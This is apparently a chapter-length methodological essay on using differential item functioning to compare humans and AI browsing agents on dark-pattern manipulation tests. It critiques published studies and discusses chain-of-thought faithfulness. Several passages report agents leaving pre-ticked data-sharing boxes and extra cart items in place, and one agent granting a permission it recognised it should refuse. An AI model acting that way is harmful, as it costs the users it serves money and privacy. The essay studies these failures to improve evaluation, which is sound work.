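An invariance test evaluates a whole set of items at once. A benchmark builder usually also wants to know which pages cause invariance to fail, and simpler methods can find them by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). *Child development with the D-score* gives climbing stairs as an example of DIF. A child who grew up in a place with few stairs has had less practice, so the item is harder for that child than for an equally developed child who grew up around stairs.

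To find such items, a tester has to match respondents before comparing them. If agents leave a box ticked more often than people do, the page may still be fair, because agents may be less resistant to manipulation in general. A DIF analysis therefore compares agents (the focal group) with people (the reference group) who did about equally well on the other pages. Testers usually match respondents on the rest score, which is a respondent's total on all items except the one under study.

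### Counting within strata

The Mantel-Haenszel method, which comes from medical statistics, sorts respondents into strata by score and compares the groups within each stratum. In an invented example, 100 people and 100 agents face a page with a preselected add-on.

| Stratum | People who avoided the pattern | Agents who avoided the pattern | Odds for people | Odds for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
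| Low rest score | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| High rest score | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 4.00 | 1.50 |

The odds are the number who avoided the pattern divided by the number who didn't. To combine the strata, let A be the number of people who avoided the pattern and B the number who fell for it, let C and D be the same numbers for agents, and let T be the stratum's total. The common odds ratio is

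sum of (A × D / T) / sum of (B × C / T)

The first stratum adds 20 × 40 / 100 = 8 to the numerator and 30 × 10 / 100 = 3 to the denominator. The second adds 40 × 20 / 100 = 8 to the numerator and 10 × 30 / 100 = 3 to the denominator. The ratio is 16 / 6 = 2.67, so at the same rest score, people's odds of avoiding the pattern are 2.67 times those of agents. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

*A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* (Henninger, Debelak and Strobl, 2022) describes a widely used scale for the size of such effects from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. The scale multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35, which gives −2.3 here. An effect is large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The example only just meets the second condition (p = .04), and the 95% interval for the odds ratio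 runs from about 1.4 to 5.0. Those figures depend on the assumption that the 100 agents are independent. If the agents were repeated runs of a few models, the interval would be much wider.

The ratio of 2.67 does not show which group is more resistant overall. In the example, each group has 50 members in each stratum, so people and agents did about equally well on the other pages. With other proportions, agents can have the higher raw rate of avoiding the pattern even though the page is harder for them in both strata. If 80 of the 100 people were in the low stratum and 80 of the 100 agents were in the high one, with the same rates in each stratum, 48 people and 52 agents would avoid the pattern.

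The ratio also doesn't explain why the page is harder for agents. Their software may have dropped the tick from the page's code, or they may be especially prone to accepting defaults. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning* describes DIF as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for calling an item biased, so someone still has to explain the difference.

### When the gap changes with the trait

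A common odds ratio assumes that the gap is about the same in every stratum, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. It can completely miss non-uniform DIF, where the gap varies between strata. If the low stratum stays the same but 30 of 50 people and 40 of 50 agents in the high stratum avoid the pattern, the sums become 8 + 3 and 3 + 8. The ratio is then exactly 1, although agents do much worse than people in the low stratum and much better in the high one. This could happen if only the stronger agents read a hidden fee in the page's code.

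Logistic regression can detect both kinds. For a respondent with rest score R and group G (0 for people, 1 for agents), it models the logarithm of the odds of avoiding the pattern as

β0 + β1 × R + β2 × G + β3 × (R × G)

The tester fits the model with the rest score alone, then adds the group, then the interaction between the two. If the second version fits better than the first, the item shows uniform DIF. If the third fits better still, the gap between people and agents varies with the rest score. In the original example, β2 would be −ln 2.67, or −0.98, and β3 would be zero.

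Both methods treat the rest score as the trait itself, but a short test measures the trait poorly. If people are more resistant than agents on average, an agent with a high rest score has probably been luckier than a person with the same score. Matching on the score therefore leaves part of the real difference between the groups. When half of the variation in rest scores is noise, about half of the average gap remains after matching and will appear as DIF on fair pages.

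Item response models avoid this by estimating the trait and the items together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, write the log-odds of passing item j as

a_j × trait + d_j + γ_j × G

Here a_j is how sensitive the item is to the trait, d_j is how easy the item is, and γ_j is its DIF. A separate part of the model lets the average trait level differ between the groups by β. The model needs enough respondents to estimate all these parameters, and its assumptions about the shape of the curves and the distribution of the trait may be wrong.

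### Chatbots take a chemistry test

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied DIF methods to chatbots' test answers for the first time, as far as they know. They wanted to help teachers find exam questions on which AI does unexpectedly well or badly. They used a chemistry test with 22 multiple-choice questions, answered by 931 high-school students, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by over 4,800 examinees.

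The six chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers attached each test as a PDF and asked for a list of final answers, 20 times per chatbot in separate sessions. They pooled the 120 runs as the focal group and removed students whose scores were outside the chatbots' range. Then they applied Mantel-Haenszel, with up to four strata, and logistic regression. For logistic regression, they required a minimum improvement in fit as well as statistical significance.

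Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 exam questions. Logistic regression flagged ten on each test, all of which Mantel-Haenszel also flagged. But on all 20 of these questions, wherever one method showed a chatbot advantage, the other showed a disadvantage. Zeinfeld and colleagues mention considerable disagreement between the methods and treat it as a reason to look for statistical artifacts.

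### A label that seems to be reversed

Two methods that test for nearly the same thing in the same data should not disagree every time. Noise would make them disagree on only some questions, but a reversed label would make them disagree on all of them. The researchers publish raw scores for the chemistry test, which can be used to check for a reversed label. The table shows five of the ten chemistry questions that both methods flagged.

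| Chemistry question | Students correct (%) | Chatbots correct (%) | Mantel-Haenszel label for chatbots | Logistic regression label for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.8 | 47.9 | Advantage | Disadvantage |
| 15 | 78.3 | 36.5 | Advantage | Disadvantage |
| 22 | 65.8 | 24.0 | Advantage | Disadvantage |
| 16 | 42.9 | 91.7 | Disadvantage | Advantage |
| 17 | 48.4 | 97.9 | Disadvantage | Advantage |

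Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 chemistry questions, and its labels contradict the raw scores on all of them. Chatbots scored lower than students on the eight questions it labeled as favoring chatbots and higher on the nine it labeled as favoring students. Logistic regression flagged ten questions, and its labels match the raw scores on all of them.

Matching can legitimately reverse a raw difference, as the example with 48 people and 52 agents showed, and Zeinfeld and colleagues present this as a strength of DIF analysis, but it can't explain these results. Averaged over the 22 questions, chatbots got 76% right and students 71%. Chatbots scored 44 points lower than students on question 6, so their average on the other 21 questions was higher than the students'. Matching would therefore compare them with better-than-average students, which should increase their deficit on question 6 and is unlikely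 to turn it into an advantage.

The two groups were probably swapped somewhere in the analysis. The paper correctly states the convention that ratios below 1 favour the chatbots. But the researchers computed the ratios with the statistics package difR, and the documentation of its *Mantel-Haenszel DIF method* shows that the user has to specify the focal group. Specifying the students would invert every ratio. It's impossible to tell from the published tables whether the swap happened at this step or later.

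Such a slip would not affect the logistic regression, on which the paper bases its conclusions. Correcting it would remove the apparent conflict between the methods, along with the examples of chatbots having a hidden advantage on questions they mostly got wrong. In a manipulation benchmark, the same mistake would lead researchers to repair the wrong pages. Comparing the sign of each DIF result with the raw scores takes a few minutes and would usually catch it.

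### What the placebo test could detect

Zeinfeld and colleagues checked how often their methods raise false alarms by replacing the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen human respondents and repeating the analysis 50 times for each test. Any flag in these reruns is a false alarm, since both groups come from the same human population.

They conclude that Mantel-Haenszel is too noisy to use alone, but their counts suggest it did better than that. It raised 28 false flags in 1,100 tests (22 questions times 50 reruns) on the chemistry test, or 2.5%, and 67 in 2,000 on the entrance exam, or 3.4%. Both rates are below the 5% expected at a 5% significance level. Logistic regression raised no false flags on the entrance exam but between 31 and 40 on the chemistry test, where most came from three questions.

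Students who got these three questions (5, 9 and 10) right did hardly better on the rest of the test than students who got them wrong. The item-total correlation, which measures this relationship, was between 0.04 and 0.11 for the three questions, well below the customary minimum of 0.20. The researchers' final rule is therefore to use logistic regression, and only on items with an item-total correlation of at least 0.20 among people. The rule is sensible, but it is based on three weak questions from one test and still needs testing on new data.

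The placebo test also doesn't account for how few chatbots there were. Its stand-ins were 60 different people, while the real focal group was six chatbots that each answered many times. Suppose six students were chosen at random and each one's answers were copied 20 times. On a question that 70% of students get right, there is a 7% chance that no more than two of the six would answer correctly. The copied group would then have at most 40 correct answers out of 120, a large gap before matching that is due only to which students were chosen. A placebo test with copied respondents would show how often such gaps survive the matching.

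Two chemistry experts then looked for reasons why the questions were flagged, using the labels from logistic regression. On question 12, the chatbots avoided the common misconception that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. They did worse on questions 6 and 7, which involve diagrams that leave out the water molecules. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew in advance which group each question favoured and did not examine the unflagged questions, some of which may have similar diagrams.

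### No answer key

Testing an item for differential functioning only requires that a higher score on it mean more of the trait. The item doesn't need a right answer, so the method can be used for resistance to manipulation, which doesn't have right answers in the sense that chemistry questions do. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* describes the same kind of analysis for questionnaires about health. For example, a tester can ask whether men and women with equal physical functioning report equal difficulty in carrying heavy objects, even though no reported level of difficulty is wrong.

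Manipulation tests can easily break that requirement. Removing an unrequested warranty indicates resistance, but an agent that ignores a truthful best-seller label may only have overlooked useful information. If a benchmark scores both as avoidance, the rest score mixes caution with inattention, and respondents matched on it may have little in common.

A DIF test on manipulated pages alone also has the same weakness as the avoidance rate. In the earlier insurance example, the preset tick influenced shoppers far more than agents, but both groups left the box ticked equally often. The item would therefore show no DIF if the groups did equally well on the other pages. To find the difference, the tester has to include the control page and test whether the effect of the manipulation differs between matched groups.

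Existing benchmarks also have too few responses per person. In SusBench, most people saw each category only once or twice, so a rest score for urgency or preselection alone would be based on one page or none. Matching on all categories together uses more pages, but it assumes that resistance to a ticked box and resistance to a guilt-inducing button reflect one trait, which is in doubt. The rule about item-total correlations would probably exclude many pages for the same reason.

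### Matching on suspect pages

The method is also partly circular, because testing one page involves matching respondents on their scores on the other pages, which may be just as faulty. Consider ten pages that people pass half the time, and suppose that agents are equally resistant but always fail three of them because they can't click the close button. An agent with a total score of 5 must have passed five of the seven sound pages, or 71%, while a person with the same total passed about half of them. The three faulty pages therefore make agents appear to do better than matched people on each sound page, with an odds ratio of about 2.5 in the agents' favour.

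The usual remedy is to match on anchor items, which the tester assumes work alike in both groups. When these items are unknown, statisticians look for them by purification. Henninger and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, the tester runs the analysis on all items, removes the flagged ones from the matching score and runs the analysis once more. In the second, the tester keeps repeating this until two consecutive rounds flag the same items. Purification generally does better in simulations, and Henninger and colleagues firmly recommend it.

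Purification improves detection when the faulty items mostly favour one group but can reduce it when their effects are balanced, according to *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012). Zwick still advises using it when the likely pattern is unknown. In the ten-page example, the first round would flag all ten pages if the sample were large enough. That would leave no anchors, so the tester would have to remove the worst pages first. Chen and colleagues add that purification uses the same data to choose the anchors and to test the other items, which makes the p-values unreliable.

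Zeinfeld and colleagues do not describe a purification step, and purification might have been difficult. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 46 of their 62 questions, and removing those would leave only five anchors on the chemistry test. Some of the flags may be an artifact of matching on contaminated rest scores.

### A shift that every page shares

Purification can't correct an artifact that is the same on every page, such as clumsy clicking that lowers all of an agent's scores alike. Chen and colleagues show why with a model in which adding any number c to the difference in average trait level, and subtracting a_j × c from each item's DIF, leaves every predicted answer unchanged. For tests of three or more items, this shift is the only thing in the model that unlimited data could not determine.

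Choosing an anchor settles by assumption which items function differently, and the choice can matter a great deal. In DECEPTICON, sneaking worked in 54.5% of people's trials and 50.0% of o3's, while social proof worked in 17.7% and 60.0%. If sneaking is the anchor, o3 is slightly more resistant than people, and something about the social proof pages makes them much harder for it to resist. If social proof is the anchor, o3 has about seven times people's odds of giving in, and the sneaking pages are unusually easy for it to resist. The published rates are compatible with both readings, although this rough comparison doesn't match respondents and assumes that both categories are equally sensitive to the trait.

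Chen and colleagues propose choosing the shift that minimises total differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose eight of ten equally sensitive items are fair and two have a DIF of 1. The total is 2 with the fair items as the baseline and 8 with the other two, so the method correctly uses the fair items. But it depends on most items being fair. If eight items had the same flaw and two were sound, the method would use the flawed eight as the baseline, underestimate agents' resistance and wrongly flag the two sound items as biased in agents' favour.

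That assumption is plausible for school exams, where experts have spent a long time on the questions, as Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) observe in *Anchor Point Selection*. It is harder to defend for manipulation benchmarks. Many pages in SusBench come from a few shared templates, so one flaw in a template could affect a whole category. Strobl and colleagues also warn that with real data, nobody can check whether the selection of anchors worked. Their method at least makes the problem visible by sliding one group's item difficulties past the other's and plotting how well they line up at each position. Several peaks suggest several clusters of items, each of which would make a different anchor.

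Some evidence suggests that a shared shift is a real danger with language models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 models. It attributes 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people, to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale or choose one labelled option, whatever the question. When declining always counts as a pass, a DIF analysis would likewise misclassify a shopping agent's habit of declining every offer as resistance.

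Testers can choose anchors better by checking the pages directly than by relying on scores. If a page has a ticked box, for example, they can confirm that the model's input shows the tick and that the agent can untick the box when the user asks. These checks don't prove that the page works the same way for people and agents, but a page that fails either one should not be an anchor.

### Testing a whole category

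When DIF on a single page is too small to detect, a tester can bundle pages that are likely to share a cause and test them together, as Roussos and Stout (1996) describe in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*. A common procedure for this is SIBTEST, which estimates how much the two groups' expected scores differ after matching. *Validation of a mobility item bank for older patients in primary care* applied SIBTEST to groups of questions about mobility, and explains that a bundle's effect is the sum of its items' effects.

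Summing responses across five urgency pages can reveal a difference that is too small to detect on any one page. Suppose that each group has 100 independent respondents, and that agents avoid each pattern 8 percentage points less often than matched people. The margin of error for a single page is about 14 points, so none of the five differences would be significant. The summed difference is 0.40 of a page out of five, with a margin of about 0.31, so it would be significant. This calculation assumes that responses to the five pages are unrelated among respondents with the same trait level, and the margin would grow if they weren't. Summing can also hide DIF, because differences that favour agents on two pages would cancel out equal differences that favour people on two others.

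The pages used to match people and agents have to come from outside the bundle. A test of urgency would compare people and agents who are equally resistant to, say, ticked boxes and hidden fees. A significant result would mean that agents do worse on urgency than their performance elsewhere predicts. This could be because the countdown timers share a technical flaw, such as a close button that agents can't find, or because agents really are more sensitive to urgency than to other patterns.

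The theory behind SIBTEST allows for both explanations. *Examination of Gender-Related Differential Item Functioning Through Poly-BW Indices* explains that DIF arises when an item also measures a second, unintended construct on which the matched groups differ. In a mathematics exam, that construct might be reading skill, which the examiners would want to remove, but for someone studying urgency it may be the subject of the research. Deleting the flagged pages would then make the benchmark look fairer by discarding its most interesting result. A tester can try to separate the two explanations by repairing the close buttons and running the bundle again.

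### When every model is a group

Treating agents as a single focal group assumes that a page works the same way for all of them. If different pages are hard for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, their average may describe neither model, and it may be better to treat each model as a separate group.

Comparing groups in pairs becomes unmanageable as the number of groups grows. ABxLab's 17 models form 136 pairs, so on a benchmark of 100 pages, tests at the 5% level would raise about 680 false flags even if no page showed DIF. Small groups can make the problem worse, according to *Culturally Responsive Measurement* (2026), which proposes a machine-learning method instead. difR's *Generalized Mantel-Haenszel DIF method* tests several groups at once. Other methods estimate all the DIF effects together and shrink the small ones towards zero. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups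 Using Group Pairwise Penalty* presents one such method and analyses 19 science questions from PISA, the international school test, in ten countries and economies. All 19 questions showed some DIF, and on most of them the ten fell into three to six clusters. When many models are compared, there may likewise be no page that works the same way for all of them and could serve as an anchor.

These methods also need respondents within each group who differ on the trait, which repeated runs of one model do not provide. A tester can still check whether the gap between two models is unusually large on certain pages, which is useful but does not compare respondents matched on a trait.

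A more promising design uses models as the respondents and test conditions as the groups. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 open models the same mathematics and general-knowledge questions in up to 11 languages. As anchors, they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than expected from its difficulty in English, after allowing for the general difficulty of the language, and corrected for the number of tests.

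They conclude that the instability comes from particular questions rather than a language as a whole. On the mathematics test, the ranking of questions by difficulty agreed moderately well across languages (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1). The ranking by how sharply questions separate strong models from weak ones hardly agreed (0.19), which suggests that a test for non-uniform DIF would be much less stable than one for uniform DIF. Their choice of anchors is circular too, because it relies on the same answers as the DIF test.

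Manipulation researchers could replace the languages with observation formats and give the same models each page as a screenshot, as code and as an accessibility tree. The models' weights would be the same in every group, so if a page became unusually easy or hard in one format, the likely cause would be the format or how models read it. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026) used a similar design with prompts, treating 6,005 combinations of wording and layout as groups for five open models. It warns that changing a prompt can alter both the difficulty of a task and the model's ability to do it. Changing the observation format could do the same, since a model that reads screenshots badly will do worse on every page, including the anchors.

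## Whether the same failure has the same cause

DIF analysis can show where agents do worse than matched people, but not why. Even similar scores, such as the overall rates Guo and colleagues found in SusBench, can have different causes. A shopper may leave a pre-ticked insurance box alone because they never read that part of the page, while an agent may read it and leave it ticked because nobody asked it to untick anything. Larger print might help the shopper avoid the charge, but it wouldn't help the agent.

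Two studies provide more direct evidence about causes than the benchmarks do. One compared the reasons people and agents gave for their actions, and the other varied how much a model reasoned before it chose.

### The reasons people and agents gave

Tang and colleagues took 16 dark patterns from the hierarchy by Gray and colleagues and built one website for each. Six agents attempted every task. Four used Browser Use with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the other two were commercial products, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use. The researchers told the agents that they could stop if they felt stuck or didn't want to continue, because people sometimes escape a manipulative page by giving up. They also collected written reasons for the agents' actions, which Operator gave only afterwards, when asked.

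Then 22 people did the same tasks. Each did eight alone and eight while watching a recording of Operator at work, which they could pause or skip, so about 11 people faced each pattern alone.

| Pattern and how it appeared | People who avoided it alone (%) | Four Browser Use agents | Operator and Computer Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Disclosure: subscribing means sharing data | 25.0 | All fell for it | Both stopped to ask |
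| Bad Defaults: a ticked box for sharing data | 33.3 | All fell for it | Both stopped to ask |
| Trick Questions: a confusing consent box | 45.5 | Three fell for it | Both stopped to ask |
| Hiding Information: an extra item in the cart | 70.0 | All fell for it | Both avoided it |
| Social Proof: "300+ bought in past month" | 100.0 | All avoided it | Both avoided it |

The hardest item for people was Hidden Information, a clause about data sharing deep inside a scrolling box of terms. Only 20.0% of them avoided it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all failed to avoid it too.

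Tang and colleagues conclude that people and agents fail on similar patterns for different reasons. When people explained their failures, the most common reason by far was skimming, which the researchers recorded 20 times. Others acted from habit. One participant accepted a forced registration because some websites require a login before users can post. In six cases people weren't concerned about sharing their data, so the scoring rule may have counted a deliberate choice as a failure.

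The researchers attribute the agents' failures to pursuing the task at the expense of protecting the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted the ticked consent box and left it alone, and one explained that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed a duplicate item in the cart and proceeded to checkout. But such cases seem to have been a minority. The researchers recorded 16 cases in which an agent was unaware of the pattern and five in which it noticed the pattern but considered it irrelevant. Failing to notice was thus the most common explanation for both groups.

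The design of three items also partly guarantees the conclusion about task pursuit. Respondents could avoid Forced Disclosure, Hidden Information and Forced Registration only by abandoning the task, so an agent that subscribed to a content creator as instructed was counted as failing. It might have put too much weight on finishing, or it might have taken the instruction as permission to accept the terms. The ticked box and the extra cart item are better evidence, because a respondent could correct them and still finish the task. Operator and Computer Use both dealt with the extra item, so leaving it in the cart isn't a weakness of agents in general.

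### Avoiding a pattern without noticing it

The agents often avoided patterns that they never mentioned. All six resisted social proof, scarcity, urgency and shaming, yet none explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 patterns. GPT-4o passed a test item with emotional language in a product description by "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". To pass the urgency item, a respondent had to buy paperclips with no countdown timer beside them. An agent that always buys the cheapest product will pass whenever the timer is beside a more expensive one. Tang and colleagues warn that such results create an "illusion of safety".

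People also often avoided patterns by luck. When participants working alone avoided a pattern, the researchers most often recorded a personal preference as the reason, such as liking a brand or a picture (47 times). They recorded recognition of the provider's deceptive intent only 22 times. Participants said they had seen nothing deceptive after 59% of the tasks they did alone.

Even this may overstate how much people normally notice. The researchers did not reveal the study's purpose beforehand, but the questionnaire after each task defined deceptive design and asked whether the participant had just seen any. From the second task on, participants had good reason to look for it. They also explained their choices after answering that question, so some may have recognised the trick only in hindsight.

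When people oversaw Operator, their avoidance rate for Bad Defaults rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. Across the 16 patterns, the rate rose for ten, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. But participants noticed less, reporting nothing deceptive after 66% of the tasks they oversaw, partly because they watched only the product or tab the agent had chosen. Many avoided the patterns by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

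These results are suggestive at best. With one website per pattern, the figure for Bad Defaults describes a single consent box. If that figure represents four of 12 people, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 61%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. There were also no control pages, and Operator's pauses came from a built-in policy of asking before sensitive actions, so it might have paused on an honest page too.

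### Turning a model's reasoning up

Halimeh and colleagues used newer models and included a control condition. They adapted a human experiment from *Who can be nudged?* (Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, 2020), in which shoppers bought six groceries for a dinner with friends, choosing between two products for each. In the default condition, the shop had already selected one product of each pair. In the social influence condition, a label marked one as the customers' favourite. The researchers varied which product was the target of the nudge, so if the nudge had no effect, people or agents would choose the target half the time.

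The 3,600 simulated agents were repeated runs of six models, with reasoning either off or set to high, and they made 21,600 choices. Ingendahl and colleagues tested 519 people in their first experiment and 1,042 in their second. The human percentages below are converted from their regression estimates.

| Condition | Agents, reasoning off (%) | Agents, high reasoning (%) | People, first experiment (%) | People, second experiment (%) |
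|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50 | About 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Default | 92 | 86 | 62 | 61 |
| Social influence | 96 | 98 | 58 | 62 |
| Both nudges | Not tested | Not tested | 71 | 70 |

Both nudges influenced agents far more than people, but this may not be a stronger version of the same weakness. People already have tastes in bread and coffee, whereas the agents had to pick a "preferred product" without knowing what their user liked, so high customer satisfaction was a sensible way to break a tie. The label for people was also slightly different, referring to recommendations rather than satisfaction.

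High reasoning roughly halved the odds that an agent kept the default and raised the odds that it followed the social cue by about 70%. That increase was only two percentage points because the agents already followed the cue nearly every time. Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both changes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes automatic from reflective thinking and underlies Hansen and Jespersen's types of nudge. Under this theory, reflection should weaken a default and strengthen a social cue.

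The averages combine models with very different results. With high reasoning, the rate at which Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default fell from 84% to 48%, which is about chance. The rate fell from 84% to 73% for GPT-5.4 and by five points or less for the other four models. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for nearly two thirds of the combined drop. The rate for the social cue rose most with GPT-5.4-mini, from 91% to 99%, and fell by about a point with GPT-5.4.

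Turning reasoning off also affected the models differently. As a check, the researchers asked the models to count letters in words, a task that usually requires working through the word step by step. Accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with it on, but both Claude models scored 100% either way. With reasoning nominally off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still spelled out the word in 87% of its visible answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 100%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.4% for GPT-5.4-mini. The setting may therefore have changed little about how the Claude models deliberated, so their steady response to defaults is weak evidence that deliberation doesn't matter.

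### A shared mechanism or a shared pattern

If people and agents shared the mechanism that dual-process theory describes, making people think harder should have a similar effect. In their second experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues tried this by telling half the participants that they would have to justify their choices in writing to an expert committee. These participants spent an average of 181 seconds in the shop, compared with 148 for the others, and wrote about twice as much. Both nudges still worked just as well on them.

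The null result is fairly informative for defaults. The instruction changed the log-odds of choosing the default by 0.04, give or take about 0.27, whereas high reasoning lowered them by 0.67 in agents, well outside that range. However, warning people about a committee is a much milder treatment than switching on a model's reasoning, and participants who received the warning remembered the products no better than the others did. The first experiment also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly less likely to keep the default, but the second did not replicate this.

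The two studies therefore share only the finding that both nudges shift choices. The effect of further thought fit dual-process theory better in the agents than in the people. This difference makes it harder to infer a common mechanism from the agents' results, though Halimeh and colleagues do not draw that inference.

Researchers often assume that people keep defaults to save effort, but Ingendahl and colleagues consider their results inconsistent with that explanation. People may also read a default as a recommendation or be reluctant to give up what they seem to have already. Until researchers know which explanation is right for people, they can't establish that agents fail for the same reason.

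### Written reasoning as evidence

Most claims about why agents fail rely on the text that a model writes before it acts. Such text is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that warns models against giving reasons that played no part and against leaving out something causally important. Omission is the greater danger in a manipulation test, where an agent might buy a product because of its "best seller" label and mention only the price.

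*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the answers of 16 models depended on each step they wrote. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary on sentiment and mathematics tasks. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. How far a model's written reasoning can be trusted therefore depends on the model and the task. A step can be unnecessary without being false, since a model may have two good reasons or find the question easy. None of the tasks involved a choice under manipulation.

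A trace can also disagree with the answer. In the letter-counting check, models often counted the letters correctly in the trace and then gave the wrong total, so Halimeh and colleagues graded only final answers. They caution that a provider may return a summary instead of the full reasoning. An agent whose trace never mentions a countdown timer may still have taken it into account.

Traces are more reliable as evidence of what reached the model. When DeepSeek V3 wrote that a box was ticked, the tick must have been in its input, so the failure can't be due to missing page content. Cuvin and colleagues describe an agent that faced a consent question asking whether the user opposed not allowing the site to pass on personal data. The agent identified the wording as deceptive and worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", but then answered yes, giving the permission it wanted to refuse.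 The trace rules out a failure to notice the deceptive wording, although it can't prove which step in the model's processing went wrong.

People's explanations have similar problems. Tang and colleagues interviewed participants after each task and acknowledge that participants' memories may be inaccurate. They contrast human habit with agents' pursuit of the task, but this contrast relies on two kinds of self-report, and either may leave out the real cause.

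### Changing one cause at a time

A stronger test compares pages that are identical except for one feature, which should affect the agent under one explanation but not the others. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses such pairs to study misleading charts, changing only the chart and keeping the workflow, available actions and scoring the same. The same approach can distinguish between three explanations for why an agent leaves the insurance box ticked.

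| Change to the test | It never noticed the tick | It saw removal as extra work outside the task | It took the tick for the user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain notice states that insurance is selected | Fewer failures | Little change | Little change |
| Removing the insurance takes four clicks, not one | Little change | More failures | Little change |
| The user mentions that the shop filled in the form | Little change | Little change | Fewer failures |

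These predictions are simplified, since a remark about the form could also prompt an agent to look at it more closely. Using all three changes helps because each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

The tester then has to make the same changes for people and compare the effects. Suppose that people and agents both fail 40% of the time when removing the insurance takes one click, but with four clicks people fail 55% of the time and agents 80%. The extra clicks add 15 points for people and 40 for agents. With 100 independent respondents in each of the four groups, the 25-point difference between these effects has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it would be significant and would show that the effort of removing the insurance matters more for agents, at least on this page. If the effects were equal, a common cause would be more plausible but still unproven, because extra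 clicks could increase failures caused by inertia in people and by a narrow reading of the task in agents.

Existing studies contain parts of such a test. Cuvin and colleagues reduced the effectiveness of dark patterns by 12% on average when they gave their agents a general warning, and by 28.6% when a second model identified the particular element to avoid. If agents failed only because they didn't notice the patterns, identifying the element should have prevented most failures. It helped greatly with urgency and social proof, but patterns that took several steps to undo remained difficult. This fits the idea that the effort needed to undo a pattern matters. However, the researchers did not vary the number of steps on the same page or give people the same warnings.

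The effect of the reasoning budget is harder to interpret. When Cuvin and colleagues raised the limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the share of trials in which dark patterns worked rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. Task success also rose, from 16.4% to 26.9%. The agent neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern in at least 46% of trials with the small budget, but that share could be as low as 2% with the large one, if no trial counted as both. The pattern succeeded 2.3 times as often as the agent did with the small budget and 2.6 times as often with the large one. Longer reasoning may have made the model more susceptible, but much of the increase may have come from the agent getting far enough for the pattern to work, the problem Ersoy and colleagues found with agents that stall. Running control pages at both budgets would help separate the two effects. For o3, more reasoning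 made no clear difference.

A strict time limit would be a good test of the claim that people fail by skimming, since it should make skimmers miss more hidden clauses. None of these studies imposed one. Time pressure also has no exact equivalent for an agent, which doesn't feel rushed by a clock. A tester could limit the agent's steps or reasoning tokens, but a tight limit might stop it from finishing the task. Similar changes in people's and agents' scores could then have quite different causes, so the tester would also need to check how each limit affects performance on pages without manipulation.

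### Whether a category needs a common cause

A functionalist would object that failures can belong to the same category without sharing a cause, because functionalism defines things by what they do, not by what they are made of. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch are both clocks, although their mechanisms have little in common. Similarly, "susceptible to defaults" could describe any shopper, human or artificial, that chooses an option more often when it is preselected. Halimeh and colleagues lean towards this view when they argue that the dual-process pattern is "separable from its human substrate" and may apply to any system trained to follow instructions and human preferences.

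For some purposes this is enough. A regulator deciding whether to ban preselected insurance needs to know that it costs customers money, whether they shop themselves or use an agent. A shared category also lets researchers look for the same effect in very different systems. The control condition in the grocery experiment supports this use of "default" much better than a raw avoidance rate could.

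The difficulty comes in using the category to predict what will happen under new conditions. A rocking ship disturbs a pendulum clock but hardly affects a quartz watch, so knowing that both keep time doesn't help a sailor choose between them. Likewise, we can't tell whether more time to think will protect people or agents just from knowing that defaults influence both. A functionalist can define the category to include how its members respond to new conditions, but would then need to test those responses to find out whether people and agents both belong in it.

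The cause also matters for choosing a remedy. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that websites add machine-readable tags to preselected options so that agents can recognise them. A tag would help an agent that missed the tick, but it would do little for one that saw the tick and decided it needed no action, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the consent task. That agent might do better with a standing instruction to remove anything the user didn't request, which would be of limited use to a person who never reads the page.

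## Comparing susceptibility from one model to another

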